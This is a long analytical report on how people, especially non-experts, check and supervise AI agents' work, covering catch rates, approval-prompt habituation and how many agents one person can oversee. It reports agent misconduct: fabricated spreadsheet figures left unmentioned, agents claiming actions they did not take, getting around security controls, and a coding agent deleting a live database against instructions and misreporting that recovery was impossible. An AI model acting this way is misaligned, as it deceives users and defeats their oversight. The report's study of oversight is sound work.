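The optimistic reading of this research is that AI helps people most where they know least, and interviews give this some support. In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), 80% of participants rated their confidence in their main field at least 8 out of 10, but only 27% did so for their second field, where they found AI more useful. One participant learned little from AI about operations management, her own subject, but found it educational in labour economics. At BCG, too, the people with the least coding experience gained the most on coding and statistics.

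Someone who knows almost nothing about a field can gain a lot from AI help and still produce poor work. People are also less able to tell whether an answer is right in a field they don't know, so feeling that they learned a lot is weak evidence that they did. System administrators interviewed for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026) said that AI let them take on more advanced tasks. One estimated that AI completes 60% to 70% of a task and said that the adjustments needed to finish it still take expertise.

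Outsiders can sometimes get good work out of AI. With its help, marketing specialists at IG wrote articles nearly as good as the writers', and consultants did most of a data-cleaning task in a programming language they had never used. Both groups improved when judged by independent standards, so the result didn't depend on users' opinions of their own work. In the study by Ma and colleagues, outsiders did badly with an agent, but the experts were hardly reliable either.

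The more successful outsiders all had some idea of what a good result looks like. IADS's *Why some junior employees work well with AI—and others don’t* (2026) describes a study of agent use at the accounting firm KPMG that supports this. Researchers followed 523 professionals and found that early-career staff got value from AI through how they directed, evaluated and refined its output, and that fluency with the tools wasn't enough. The coffee company's marketing manager could direct, evaluate and refine AI's work on an advert, but not yet on a forecast.

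Better models may reduce how much she needs to know. An agent that avoids leakage without being told to would have given her a sound forecast from the same two sentences. So far, though, outsiders don't appear to be catching up. Between October 2025 and April 2026, success rates in Claude Code rose for both software workers and everyone else, but the gap between them stayed at five points.

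## Checking work one could not have done oneself

The coffee company's marketing manager has a ranked list of customers, two charts and a report giving the forecast's accuracy as 97%. She doesn't know that the agent relied on the voucher column, and she has no data scientist to ask. But she can still check a good deal before she sends out the offers.

### What the marketing manager can check

She can open the files to make sure they work, and compare them with her request for a ranked list of current customers and a short report. She can also look up the first twenty names in the customer database and judge whether these people seem likely to cancel. The worthless forecast could pass all of these checks, because none of them covers how the agent arrived at the list.

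| Question | What to look at in the coffee forecast | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Whether the files open and the list is complete | Anyone |
| Does it match the request? | Whether the list ranks current customers only | The manager |
| Does it look right? | Whether the top names are plausible | The manager |
| Are the assumptions right? | Whether a customer who paused deliveries for four months has "left" | The manager, if she knows that the agent had to decide this |
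| Is the method sound? | Whether the forecast uses only information from before a customer cancelled | Someone who knows about leakage |
| Is anything missing? | Whether the forecast ignores, for example, a price rise that drove people away | Someone who knows what should be there |

The manager can judge what counts as leaving better than a statistician can, but she doesn't know what the agent decided. If she doesn't know that the forecast uses the voucher column, she can't question whether it should. When Ma and colleagues had professionals build a similar forecast with an agent, four of seven experts could say afterwards which information their model used to make its predictions, but only one of ten novices could.

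The manager could even detect the leakage from her knowledge of the business. No current customer has received the voucher, so a forecast that relied on it alone would give them all the same chance of leaving, about 3%, which was the rate among last year's customers without a voucher (360 of 11,640). But 6% of all customers left last year. If the list shows each customer's estimated chance, she could see that the estimates at the top and bottom are nearly the same, and that they imply only half as many cancellations as last year. She needs no statistics for this, but she has to think to look, and then suspect a fault instead of taking the low figure as good news about customer loyalty.

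The manager could also ask an AI to check the work. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the researchers reviewed the AI's draft grades and corrected 15 of 160 scores. Most of the corrections concerned the soundness of the model, where the AI sometimes missed leakage even though its grading criteria included avoiding it. If the manager asks only whether everything is correct, she gives the AI less guidance than the researchers did.

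### When results are easier to check than to produce

Yang and Ma are more optimistic, suggesting that agents encourage people to take on tasks that are "costly to produce but relatively easy to verify". They didn't measure how long people spent checking the work or how well they checked it, so the claim is a conjecture about the tasks, though it is clearly true of some.

Suppose somebody asks an agent to seat 80 wedding guests at ten tables, with a list of relatives who must not sit together. Making the plan by hand could take an evening, while checking the agent's plan takes five minutes. The person knows all the rules, each rule is easy to test, and any plan that satisfies them is good, however the agent produced it. The results of a script that renames 500 photographs by date are similarly easy to check, as long as the originals are safe.

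A supplier contract is only partly like this. The manager can confirm that the price and delivery dates are right, but she may not notice that the contract has no clause about what happens if the coffee arrives spoiled. To find something missing, she needs to know what such contracts normally contain. The facts needed to check the forecast don't exist yet, because nobody knows which customers will leave.

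Other work is quick to check for someone who knows which check to make. In one programming task from a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, an agent wrote code to keep a running total of a member's charges. The researchers had planted a defect that made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal the defect. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Thinking of this test takes nearly all the effort, since running it takes only seconds.

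Even among short programming exercises, some faults were much easier to find than others. People fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task and 8% in the task where they did worst. Tests can prove that something is wrong, but passing them rules out only the faults they would have exposed.

People who do a task by hand check some of it as they go. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded freelancers and AI agents doing the same 16 office tasks, with three freelancers for each task. Freelancers who worked in a visual program, such as a spreadsheet or a slide editor, saw the effect of each change as they made it. Those who wrote code to produce their results more often had to stop and inspect the output. Someone who receives finished work from an agent did not see it being made, so she has to do all the checking at the end.

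Wang and colleagues report that freelancers who handed a whole task to AI worked 17.7% more slowly than those who used no AI, partly because they had to check and repair the result. This is weak evidence about how much time checking takes. Only about a quarter of the freelancers used AI, and three quarters of those used it just for single steps, so the figure seems to rest on about three people. Wang and colleagues also suspect that people who hand over a whole task are less skilled at it to begin with.

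Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people chosen to represent the US population. They found high awareness that AI makes mistakes, and many respondents said they check its output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. That comparison is a sensible way to check a date or a medical fact, but it is of little use for work an agent has made to order, such as a list of customers about to leave a particular coffee company, because no website has the same list.

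### How many faults get through

A checker's catch rate is the share of faulty results she flags as faulty, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound results she flags as faulty. These two rates and the agent's error rate determine how much faulty work she accepts.

Suppose a checker reviews 100 results, 20 of them faulty, and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. She accepts 72 of the 80 sound results. If she catches 80% of the faulty results, she also accepts four faulty ones, so 5.3% of the 76 results she accepts are faulty. If she catches only 40%, she accepts 12 faulty results, and the share rises to 14.3%. Accepting everything unread would have made the share 20%, so the weaker checker reduces it by less than a third. Her colleagues may nonetheless treat everything she accepts as checked.

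| Faulty results per 100 | Catch rate | Alarms raised | Share of alarms that are real | Share of accepted results that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 24 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 40% | 16 | 50% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 80% | 13.5 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 40% | 11.5 | 17% | 3.4% |

These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. When the agent improves and only five results in 100 are faulty, the weaker checker finds two of them and raises 9.5 false alarms on average, so only 17% of her alarms are now real. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, she spends nearly six hours for every fault she finds.

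She could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and for a newsletter she might be right. But six hours is worth spending to catch a fault that would have wasted a year's marketing budget. The table also shows that the weaker checker with the better agent accepts a smaller share of faulty work (3.4%) than the stronger checker with the worse agent (5.3%). A more reliable agent can therefore make up for an outsider's lack of expertise, at least until people stop checking because they so rarely find faults.

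Some evidence suggests that even a little success by an agent makes people less vigilant. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants some tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. When a task with a hidden defect came right after these failures, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

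An agent's results are also more likely to be faulty when the task is longer. If each of 20 steps independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 18% (1 − 0.99^20). With 100 steps, it is 63%. To keep it at 5% over 20 steps, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

Real runs don't follow this formula exactly. Agents test their own work and correct some of their mistakes, and many mistakes don't affect the final result. But a single bad decision, such as including the voucher column, can spoil every step that follows. The calculation is mainly a warning to people who are used to assistants. If they have found short answers reliable, they may expect the same of a two-hour run, even though it contains far more opportunities for error.

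### How many errors people catch

A catch rate of 40% is close to what people with relevant experience have achieved. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then showed each person an AI's scores and reasons for the same videos, having replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors had been planted.

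The raters caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They did better when the AI praised something too highly (51%) than when it was too critical (40%), and better with four-point errors (55%) than two-point errors (29%). If 20 of 100 results were faulty, someone with these overall rates would on average accept 72 sound results and 11.2 faulty ones, so 13.5% of what she accepted would be faulty.

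An outsider checking an agent's work would probably do worse than these raters, who had watched and scored every video before they saw the AI's scores and so already had an opinion to compare with. Dong and colleagues also left out errors that could only be recognised with knowledge from outside the video. One biology video contained a real error of this kind, placing the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI noticed, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The raters were experienced in teaching, but most were presumably outsiders to the subject.

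Dong and colleagues also found that raters rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was right. They take this to mean that people often recognise a problem without acting on it. A simpler explanation for the planted errors is that a rater who has already given a video four points has good reason to keep her score when the AI gives it one. The low rate of revision is more worrying where the AI was right and the rater wasn't, because people may have ignored useful advice.

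The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer to supervising an agent, because people had to find and fix faults in work they had just delegated. Each of the 36 participants had an agent write code for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the code contained a hidden defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Beginners fixed two of 12, and advanced programmers fixed eight of 14.

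People did more than run the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness was not the main problem. In 23 cases, however, they did only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its code or rerunning an existing example. In 40 cases, they tested something the task specifically required, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They didn't understand what the evidence meant in five of these cases. They recognised the defect in the other 30, but failed to fix it in four.

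So most of the losses occurred before people had any evidence to interpret, because they didn't know where to look. One participant who did know explained that the supplied example never tested whether the code treated capital and small letters alike, which was one of the requirements. The participant tested this, and the code failed. The marketing manager could also test the parts of her request that she understands, but she couldn't write a test for leakage if she had never heard of it.

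Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had found the defect. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks in which people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so this doesn't show that people would catch twice as many defects by checking for twice as long.

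*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports similar results from three studies of people who checked an agent that operates a computer. Participants read a list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, and missed small errors that greatly affected the result. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

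### Tests of people without the expertise

Few studies have directly tested non-experts checking an agent's work. The programmers above could all read code, and the raters all had teaching experience. Ma and colleagues included 12 novices, but the novices had only half an hour to both produce the work and judge it.

The study closest to the marketing manager's case is Virk and Liu's *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025). They recruited ten people in marketing, sales and similar work who used marketing data at least monthly but had no professional experience of programming or data science. An AI model had written and run code to answer eight questions about the sales of an imaginary television company, such as which factors best predict sales. Participants read a plain description of the method and the results, without seeing the code, and listed any shortcomings. Virk and Liu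 had checked the description against the code.

The conditions favoured careful checking. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who did best received a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay. Even so, no flaw was found by all ten participants, and each of them missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad decision.

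Participants needed no technical knowledge to spot several of these flaws. They were better at finding mistakes in what the AI had written than at noticing what it had left out. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Half the participants noticed. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most participants didn't object, although anybody in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. Nobody pointed out useful factors that the AI had left out of its analysis.

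Lack of statistical knowledge therefore explains only part of the failure. People had relevant knowledge but didn't apply it when the question was put in technical language. They weren't helpless with the technical material either, since about 72% of the flaws they identified involved it. But some of their objections were wrong. For example, one person thought the AI should have used more of the data to test its forecast than to build it, which is the reverse of normal practice. A manager who sent that correction to an agent might get a worse forecast.

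The results probably understate what such people could do at work, because participants couldn't open the sales records, ask the AI questions or show the analysis to a colleague. Some of the flaws Virk and Liu counted are also closer to suggestions for a better analysis, such as allowing for diminishing returns from additional promotions. A second group of 18 people saw the same kind of analysis in a clearer layout and did somewhat better, though not consistently. The AI model was older, but this matters less than usual because the study tested the people. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but those that remained might be harder to find.

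### Faults that don't show in the result

Some faulty results look like good ones because the agent has filled a gap with something plausible. Wang and colleagues asked agents to copy figures from photographs of bills into a spreadsheet. One agent couldn't read the photographs, so it made up numbers and delivered a tidy spreadsheet without mentioning the problem, even in the record of its reasoning. Another agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead.

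The 2025 agents in this comparison had success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. Today's agents are far more capable, so these rates are out of date. How the agents failed is more relevant, because users have since described similar experiences. In one case reported on Reddit, an agent said it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that it hadn't updated one of them.

A supervisor needs no special expertise to find an invented number, because she can compare the spreadsheet with the bills. If the agent made up every figure, checking one will probably reveal it. If it made up ten of 200, checking 20 at random gives her about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. But it would be strange to suspect a human assistant of inventing numbers, and she has to suspect that the agent might have done so before she thinks to check.

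A result can also be right for the wrong reasons, as in the fruit-fly analysis whose final numbers fell within the permitted margin. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, looked for this in 28 runs in which agents tried to tell two kinds of simulated particle apart by when their light reached a detector. In seven runs, the result looked right but the agent's explanation contradicted its own data or went well beyond the conditions it had tested.

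Three of these agents tried to tell the particles apart by how much of the light arrived early. This worked well at 10 metres, where the measure averaged 0.92 for one kind and 0.69 for the other, but at 25 metres both kinds averaged 0.51. The agents had explained the difference at close range with physics that their own measurements didn't support, so nobody could use their explanation to predict where the method would stop working. Twenty-eight runs of one physics problem can't show how common this is elsewhere. But a manager who checks only whether a forecast worked this year will likewise find out too late if it worked for a reason that won't apply next year.

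Mittal and colleagues, at Microsoft and the Georgia Institute of Technology, provide the broadest evidence on how agents fail the people who delegate to them. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used an AI model to find those that described such failures. The model found 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories of failure. The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of the failures described). Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0% of the failures, departed from an agreed plan in 11.5%, and reported actions they hadn't taken in 10.3%.

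These percentages show what people complain about, which depends partly on what they can see. An agent that repeats the same steps for an hour is easy to notice. Mittal and colleagues also excluded cases in which an agent wasn't good enough at the task, so a post about a badly built forecast might not have counted. Most of the communities were about programming or running AI models, so the posts provide little evidence about marketing managers.

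The 73 experienced users who later rated these categories generally thought the more serious ones would be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They expected to miss serious failures such as an agent getting around security controls, taking drastic actions without asking, or misreporting completed work. They rated an agent wrongly claiming to lack a tool as among the least serious failures.

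The most damaging failures may happen to be well hidden, or people may judge a failure more serious because it is hidden, since unnoticed damage can go on for longer. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, but either makes it risky to rely on noticing problems as they come up.

The study also shows that people can learn little about hidden failures from their own experience. At the start, only 36 of the 73 users could recall a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned an agent being too flattering, but when users read a description of this failure, 13 of 16 said they had experienced it. Five of 17 reported an agent getting around security controls. That failure may well be rarer, but users can report only the cases they discovered. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that users who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than those who hadn't.

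### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

Companies that run agents can't easily grade millions of results, so they look for signs of quality in what users do next. Yang and Ma report that users showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of responses from Perplexity's agent and 2.9% of responses from its assistant. They take this difference, like the milder signs of displeasure, to mean that the agent's work was better.

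The conclusion doesn't follow, because users are probably better at noticing faults in an assistant's answer than in an agent's work. An assistant's answer is short, and the user usually tries it at once. If the code it suggests doesn't run, she complains in her next message. An agent fixes that sort of error before she sees the work, which is a real improvement, but the errors that remain are more likely to be hard to notice.

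The complaint rate is roughly the share of responses that are faulty multiplied by the share of those faults that users notice. If 3.6% of the assistant's responses have a serious fault and users notice four fifths of them, its complaint rate will be 2.9%. If 6.5% of the agent's responses have a serious fault and users notice one fifth of them, its complaint rate will be 1.3%. In this invented case, the agent gets less than half as many complaints while making almost twice as many serious errors. The real agent could just as well make fewer serious errors than the assistant, and complaint rates alone can't show which is true.

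The measure also excludes people who took the first result and left, whether they were happy with it or had given up, and it records only what users say during the session. When the coffee company later finds out that its offers went to the wrong people, the manager is unlikely to return to the conversation to complain.

Asking users whether the work is good would not solve the problem. The more trusting participants in the study by Ma and colleagues were more satisfied with their results, which were no better than those of other participants. The programmers who missed a hidden defect were mostly confident there wasn't one.

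Complaints are most informative where faults are easy to see. If fewer people complain that an agent's booking pages don't accept bookings, the pages have almost certainly improved.

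## Approving actions and watching several agents at once

Checking an agent's finished work won't undo damage the agent did along the way. For example, the marketing manager's agent might overwrite last year's sales records or email 12,000 customers while it builds the forecast. Most products therefore give people some control during the run. People can answer approval prompts or clarifying questions, follow the agent's progress on a display, or stop the agent.

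People mostly wait for the agent to contact them. In Yang and Ma's matched sessions, Perplexity's Computer showed at least one approval prompt in 24.2% and asked an open clarifying question in 16.9%. Users stopped Computer in only 3.7% of sessions, compared with 3.4% for Search. An average Computer session contains 5.3 user messages, so if each message starts a run and these users stopped the agent once each, they stopped about one run in 140.

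### What it takes to answer a prompt well

To answer an approval prompt well, a person needs to know what the action will do, whether the task calls for it and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose the manager's agent asks to delete a folder called "export_old". Deleting it is harmless if the agent created the folder ten minutes ago, but not if a colleague keeps the only copy of the 2024 orders there. The manager can find out by opening the folder, if she thinks to do so.

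Other prompts include nothing she can open. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file setup.py contains. A programmer would have to read that file before answering, and the manager wouldn't understand it.

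So people rely on rules of thumb. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read things than to grant other kinds of access. About two thirds were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and slightly more were wary of deletions. An outsider can use these rules too, because she doesn't need to understand a command to ask why a forecast would require deleting anything. But the rules protect her files better than her results, since the agent in the coffee example ruined the forecast just by reading the voucher column.

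Clarifying questions are often easier to answer. The manager can tell the agent whether a customer who paused deliveries has left. But if it asks whether to include the voucher column, she will probably say yes because more information sounds better. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason for Claude Code to stop was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%. An outsider may well be unable to choose between approaches.

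An agent can also limit its questions to choices it treats as uncertain. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Why frequent prompts lead to habitual approval

A long run can produce dozens of permission requests, nearly all for harmless actions. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. In their survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, because people don't always notice a habit forming.

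Skimming approval prompts can even be sensible. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 20 seconds, a person has to read for about five and a half hours per dangerous prompt. She is unlikely to keep that up when nothing ever seems wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would approve even more if almost every request were safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. They may read plans more closely or find more in them to disagree with.

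The same announcement describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic, through a research vendor, paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study in which one prompt per session changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts, so rejecting prompts at random at that rate would have caught about 3% of the dangerous commands, almost as many as the testers caught late in a session.

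The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee with access to a company's database. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but the comparison doesn't show how often it would block harmless ones. Even with these reservations, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard.

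Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference is too small to mean much in a survey of this size. Reviewing the code can't make up for careless approvals, because the finished code may not show that the agent read a password file along the way.

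Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed to adjust for this because heavier users might both hear of more problems and get tired of more prompts. Developers who inspected each code change line by line were somewhat more careful about destructive commands and sensitive files, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at or because they are more careful people.

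*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether letting people set rules in advance helps, using 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno and colleagues report that those who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on an automated review. They set most of their rules to "ask", so they still received prompts, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

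### A deleted database

Habit and uninformative prompts both contribute to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, in 31 the prompt gave too little information, and a few involved both.

One accident shows what an outsider may not know to ask for. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor and founder who was not a professional programmer, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote in public posts that he had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway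 and got it back.

Lemkin's instruction was clear, but nothing in the system enforced it. An experienced programmer would normally have given the agent a copy of the data instead of access to the live version, and would have known how to restore a backup without relying on what the agent said. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically. Separating them protects people who wouldn't have thought to ask for it, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

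### Whether experienced users supervise less

Many people eventually turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. That increase is proportionally nearly as large as the rise in automatic approval, though The Decoder called it slight.

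Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have learned what the agent can do and now focus their attention where it is useful.

The rise in interruptions is weaker support for this than it looks. Users who approve every action can redirect the agent by refusing a request, but those who have turned off the prompts have to interrupt it. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals rather than reflect more supervision. People also interrupt for other reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they supply context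 or a correction in about 3% of runs.

The comparison may also reflect who becomes an experienced user as much as the effect of experience. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, a person had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, and Anthropic suggests they may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

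Some evidence suggests that users' trust in agents is justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded, and its staff know the product unusually well. Records from other companies' agents that run on Claude are less reassuring, because people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so step-by-step oversight may decline on the tasks where the most can go wrong.

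Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, lean towards the other reading. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' contributions to open-source software during 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of these contributions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of contributions from human programmers fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient overall.

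Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely, so the drop in comments points to habit. This doesn't follow, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to write, and one who has learned that an agent is reliable can reasonably spend less time checking its work. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents also improved during 2025, but they had no measure of code quality.

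A small study separates habit from trust more directly. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, mostly engineering students, judged an AI's answers about seven short videos. They became more willing to delegate as the session went on, even after the researchers adjusted for how much participants said they trusted the AI. But participants only said what they would do with a similar task in future, and most of the time they still chose to check.

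Both are probably at work. Experienced programmers give up little protection when they turn off prompts they had stopped reading, and they can test the finished code. Nobody has shown that they interrupt at the right moments. Showing this would require knowing what the agent was about to do wrong in the runs they didn't interrupt.

The case for justified trust is much weaker for outsiders. Anthropic notes that the shift from approving actions to monitoring them may be slower or take a different form when checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it. The marketing manager can turn off the approval prompts as easily as a programmer can, but she has no comparable sense of when a forecast is going wrong.

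### Watching, waiting and leaving

Interrupting at the right moment also requires someone to be watching. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because of a risky command. An outsider might recognise that the agent had misunderstood a request, but would have trouble recognising an overcomplicated approach.

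Watching is also tedious. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company, nearly all of whom use agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched for errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the display of the agent's steps hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. One participant without a technical background couldn't evaluate the steps and said, "I basically trust it."

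Leaving the agent to run caused different problems. Participants couldn't predict how long a run would take, and one said it might be five seconds or an hour. Eleven of the 12 switched to another work task while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They often stayed away longer than they intended and lost track of what the agent was doing. A clearer display might help them catch up, but many people use the waiting time to start another agent.

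### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study teams of robots have a simple formula for how many machines one person can keep supervised at the same time, which they call fan-out:

fan-out = (time an agent can be left ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

The fraction is the number of other agents the person can attend to while the first one works, and the 1 adds the first agent. Perplexity's agent ran for an average of 26 minutes in the matched sessions, and Yang and Ma assumed that the person's part took ten minutes. This gives 26/10 + 1 = 3.6, so one person could supervise three agents. Four agents would need 40 minutes of attention in every 36-minute cycle.

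Suppose an outsider needs 26 minutes to specify and check the same work, because she has to look up the terms and think of tests. Her fan-out is 26/26 + 1 = 2. The agents work as fast as before, but she can supervise one fewer.

Even these numbers are too high, because the formula leaves out the time it takes to switch between agents. The 26 minutes are spread over about five exchanges, and each time the person comes back she has to remember what the agent was doing. If that takes one minute, the ten minutes of attention become 15 and the fan-out falls to 2.7, so she can supervise two agents. The outsider's falls to 1.8, so she can properly supervise only one. The average run time is also misleading. If we use the median of nine minutes of running and ten of attention, nobody has time for a second agent.

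Longer runs raise the fan-out only if checking time doesn't grow with them. If an agent works for 52 minutes and the result takes 20 minutes to check, the fan-out is still 3.6.

The easiest way to supervise more agents is to spend less time checking each one. Someone who spends two minutes on each agent has a fan-out of 14. Starting too many agents does little harm if the finished ones wait until the person has time to check them properly, but a queue of finished work strongly tempts people to hurry. The number of agents someone runs at once is therefore a poor measure of how well they supervise.

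Most people don't run many agents at once. Johnston and colleagues measured the largest number of Codex agents each user had working at the same time in the week before 11 June 2026. About 67% of organisational users and 64% of individual users never had more than one running at a time, and most of the others peaked at two. At OpenAI, only about 11% of staff stuck to one at a time, and 28.6% reached five or more. The study counted agents as simultaneous if their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds, so these peaks may have been brief and may be a poor guide to how many agents people run in a normal working hour.

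Among the heaviest users, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile had agents running for a combined 71 hours on an average day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Even if such a person spent an eight-hour day only on supervision, each hour of agent work would get less than seven minutes of attention, compared with about 23 minutes at the rate Yang and Ma assumed. These employees may have tests that do much of the checking, or may give agents repetitive work that needs little checking. Otherwise, they can't be looking at most of the work closely.

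### The supervisor's workload

Supervising can be tiring even when it saves work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing unfamiliar code, as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents said both. Both can be true because an agent can take over the easy work and leave a shorter day made up mostly of hard judgements, much as Bainbridge described for plant operators.

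Keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents was one of the most demanding activities, with 58% rating it very or extremely demanding. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other things were more likely to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (correlation of 0.34). The strain may have made their work less satisfying, or people who already disliked the switch to agents may have found everything about it more tiring. The survey reached only current users, so it missed anyone who had quit using agents because supervising them was too exhausting.

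BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) covers a wider range of jobs, using a January 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry," a kind of mental fatigue. The people most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several agents. ITPro reports that the rate was highest in marketing, at 26%, and around 9% in management and leadership. Managers' rate may be lower because they are more used to handing work over and waiting for it, but the figures for single occupations are rough because each is based on only some of the 1,488 respondents.

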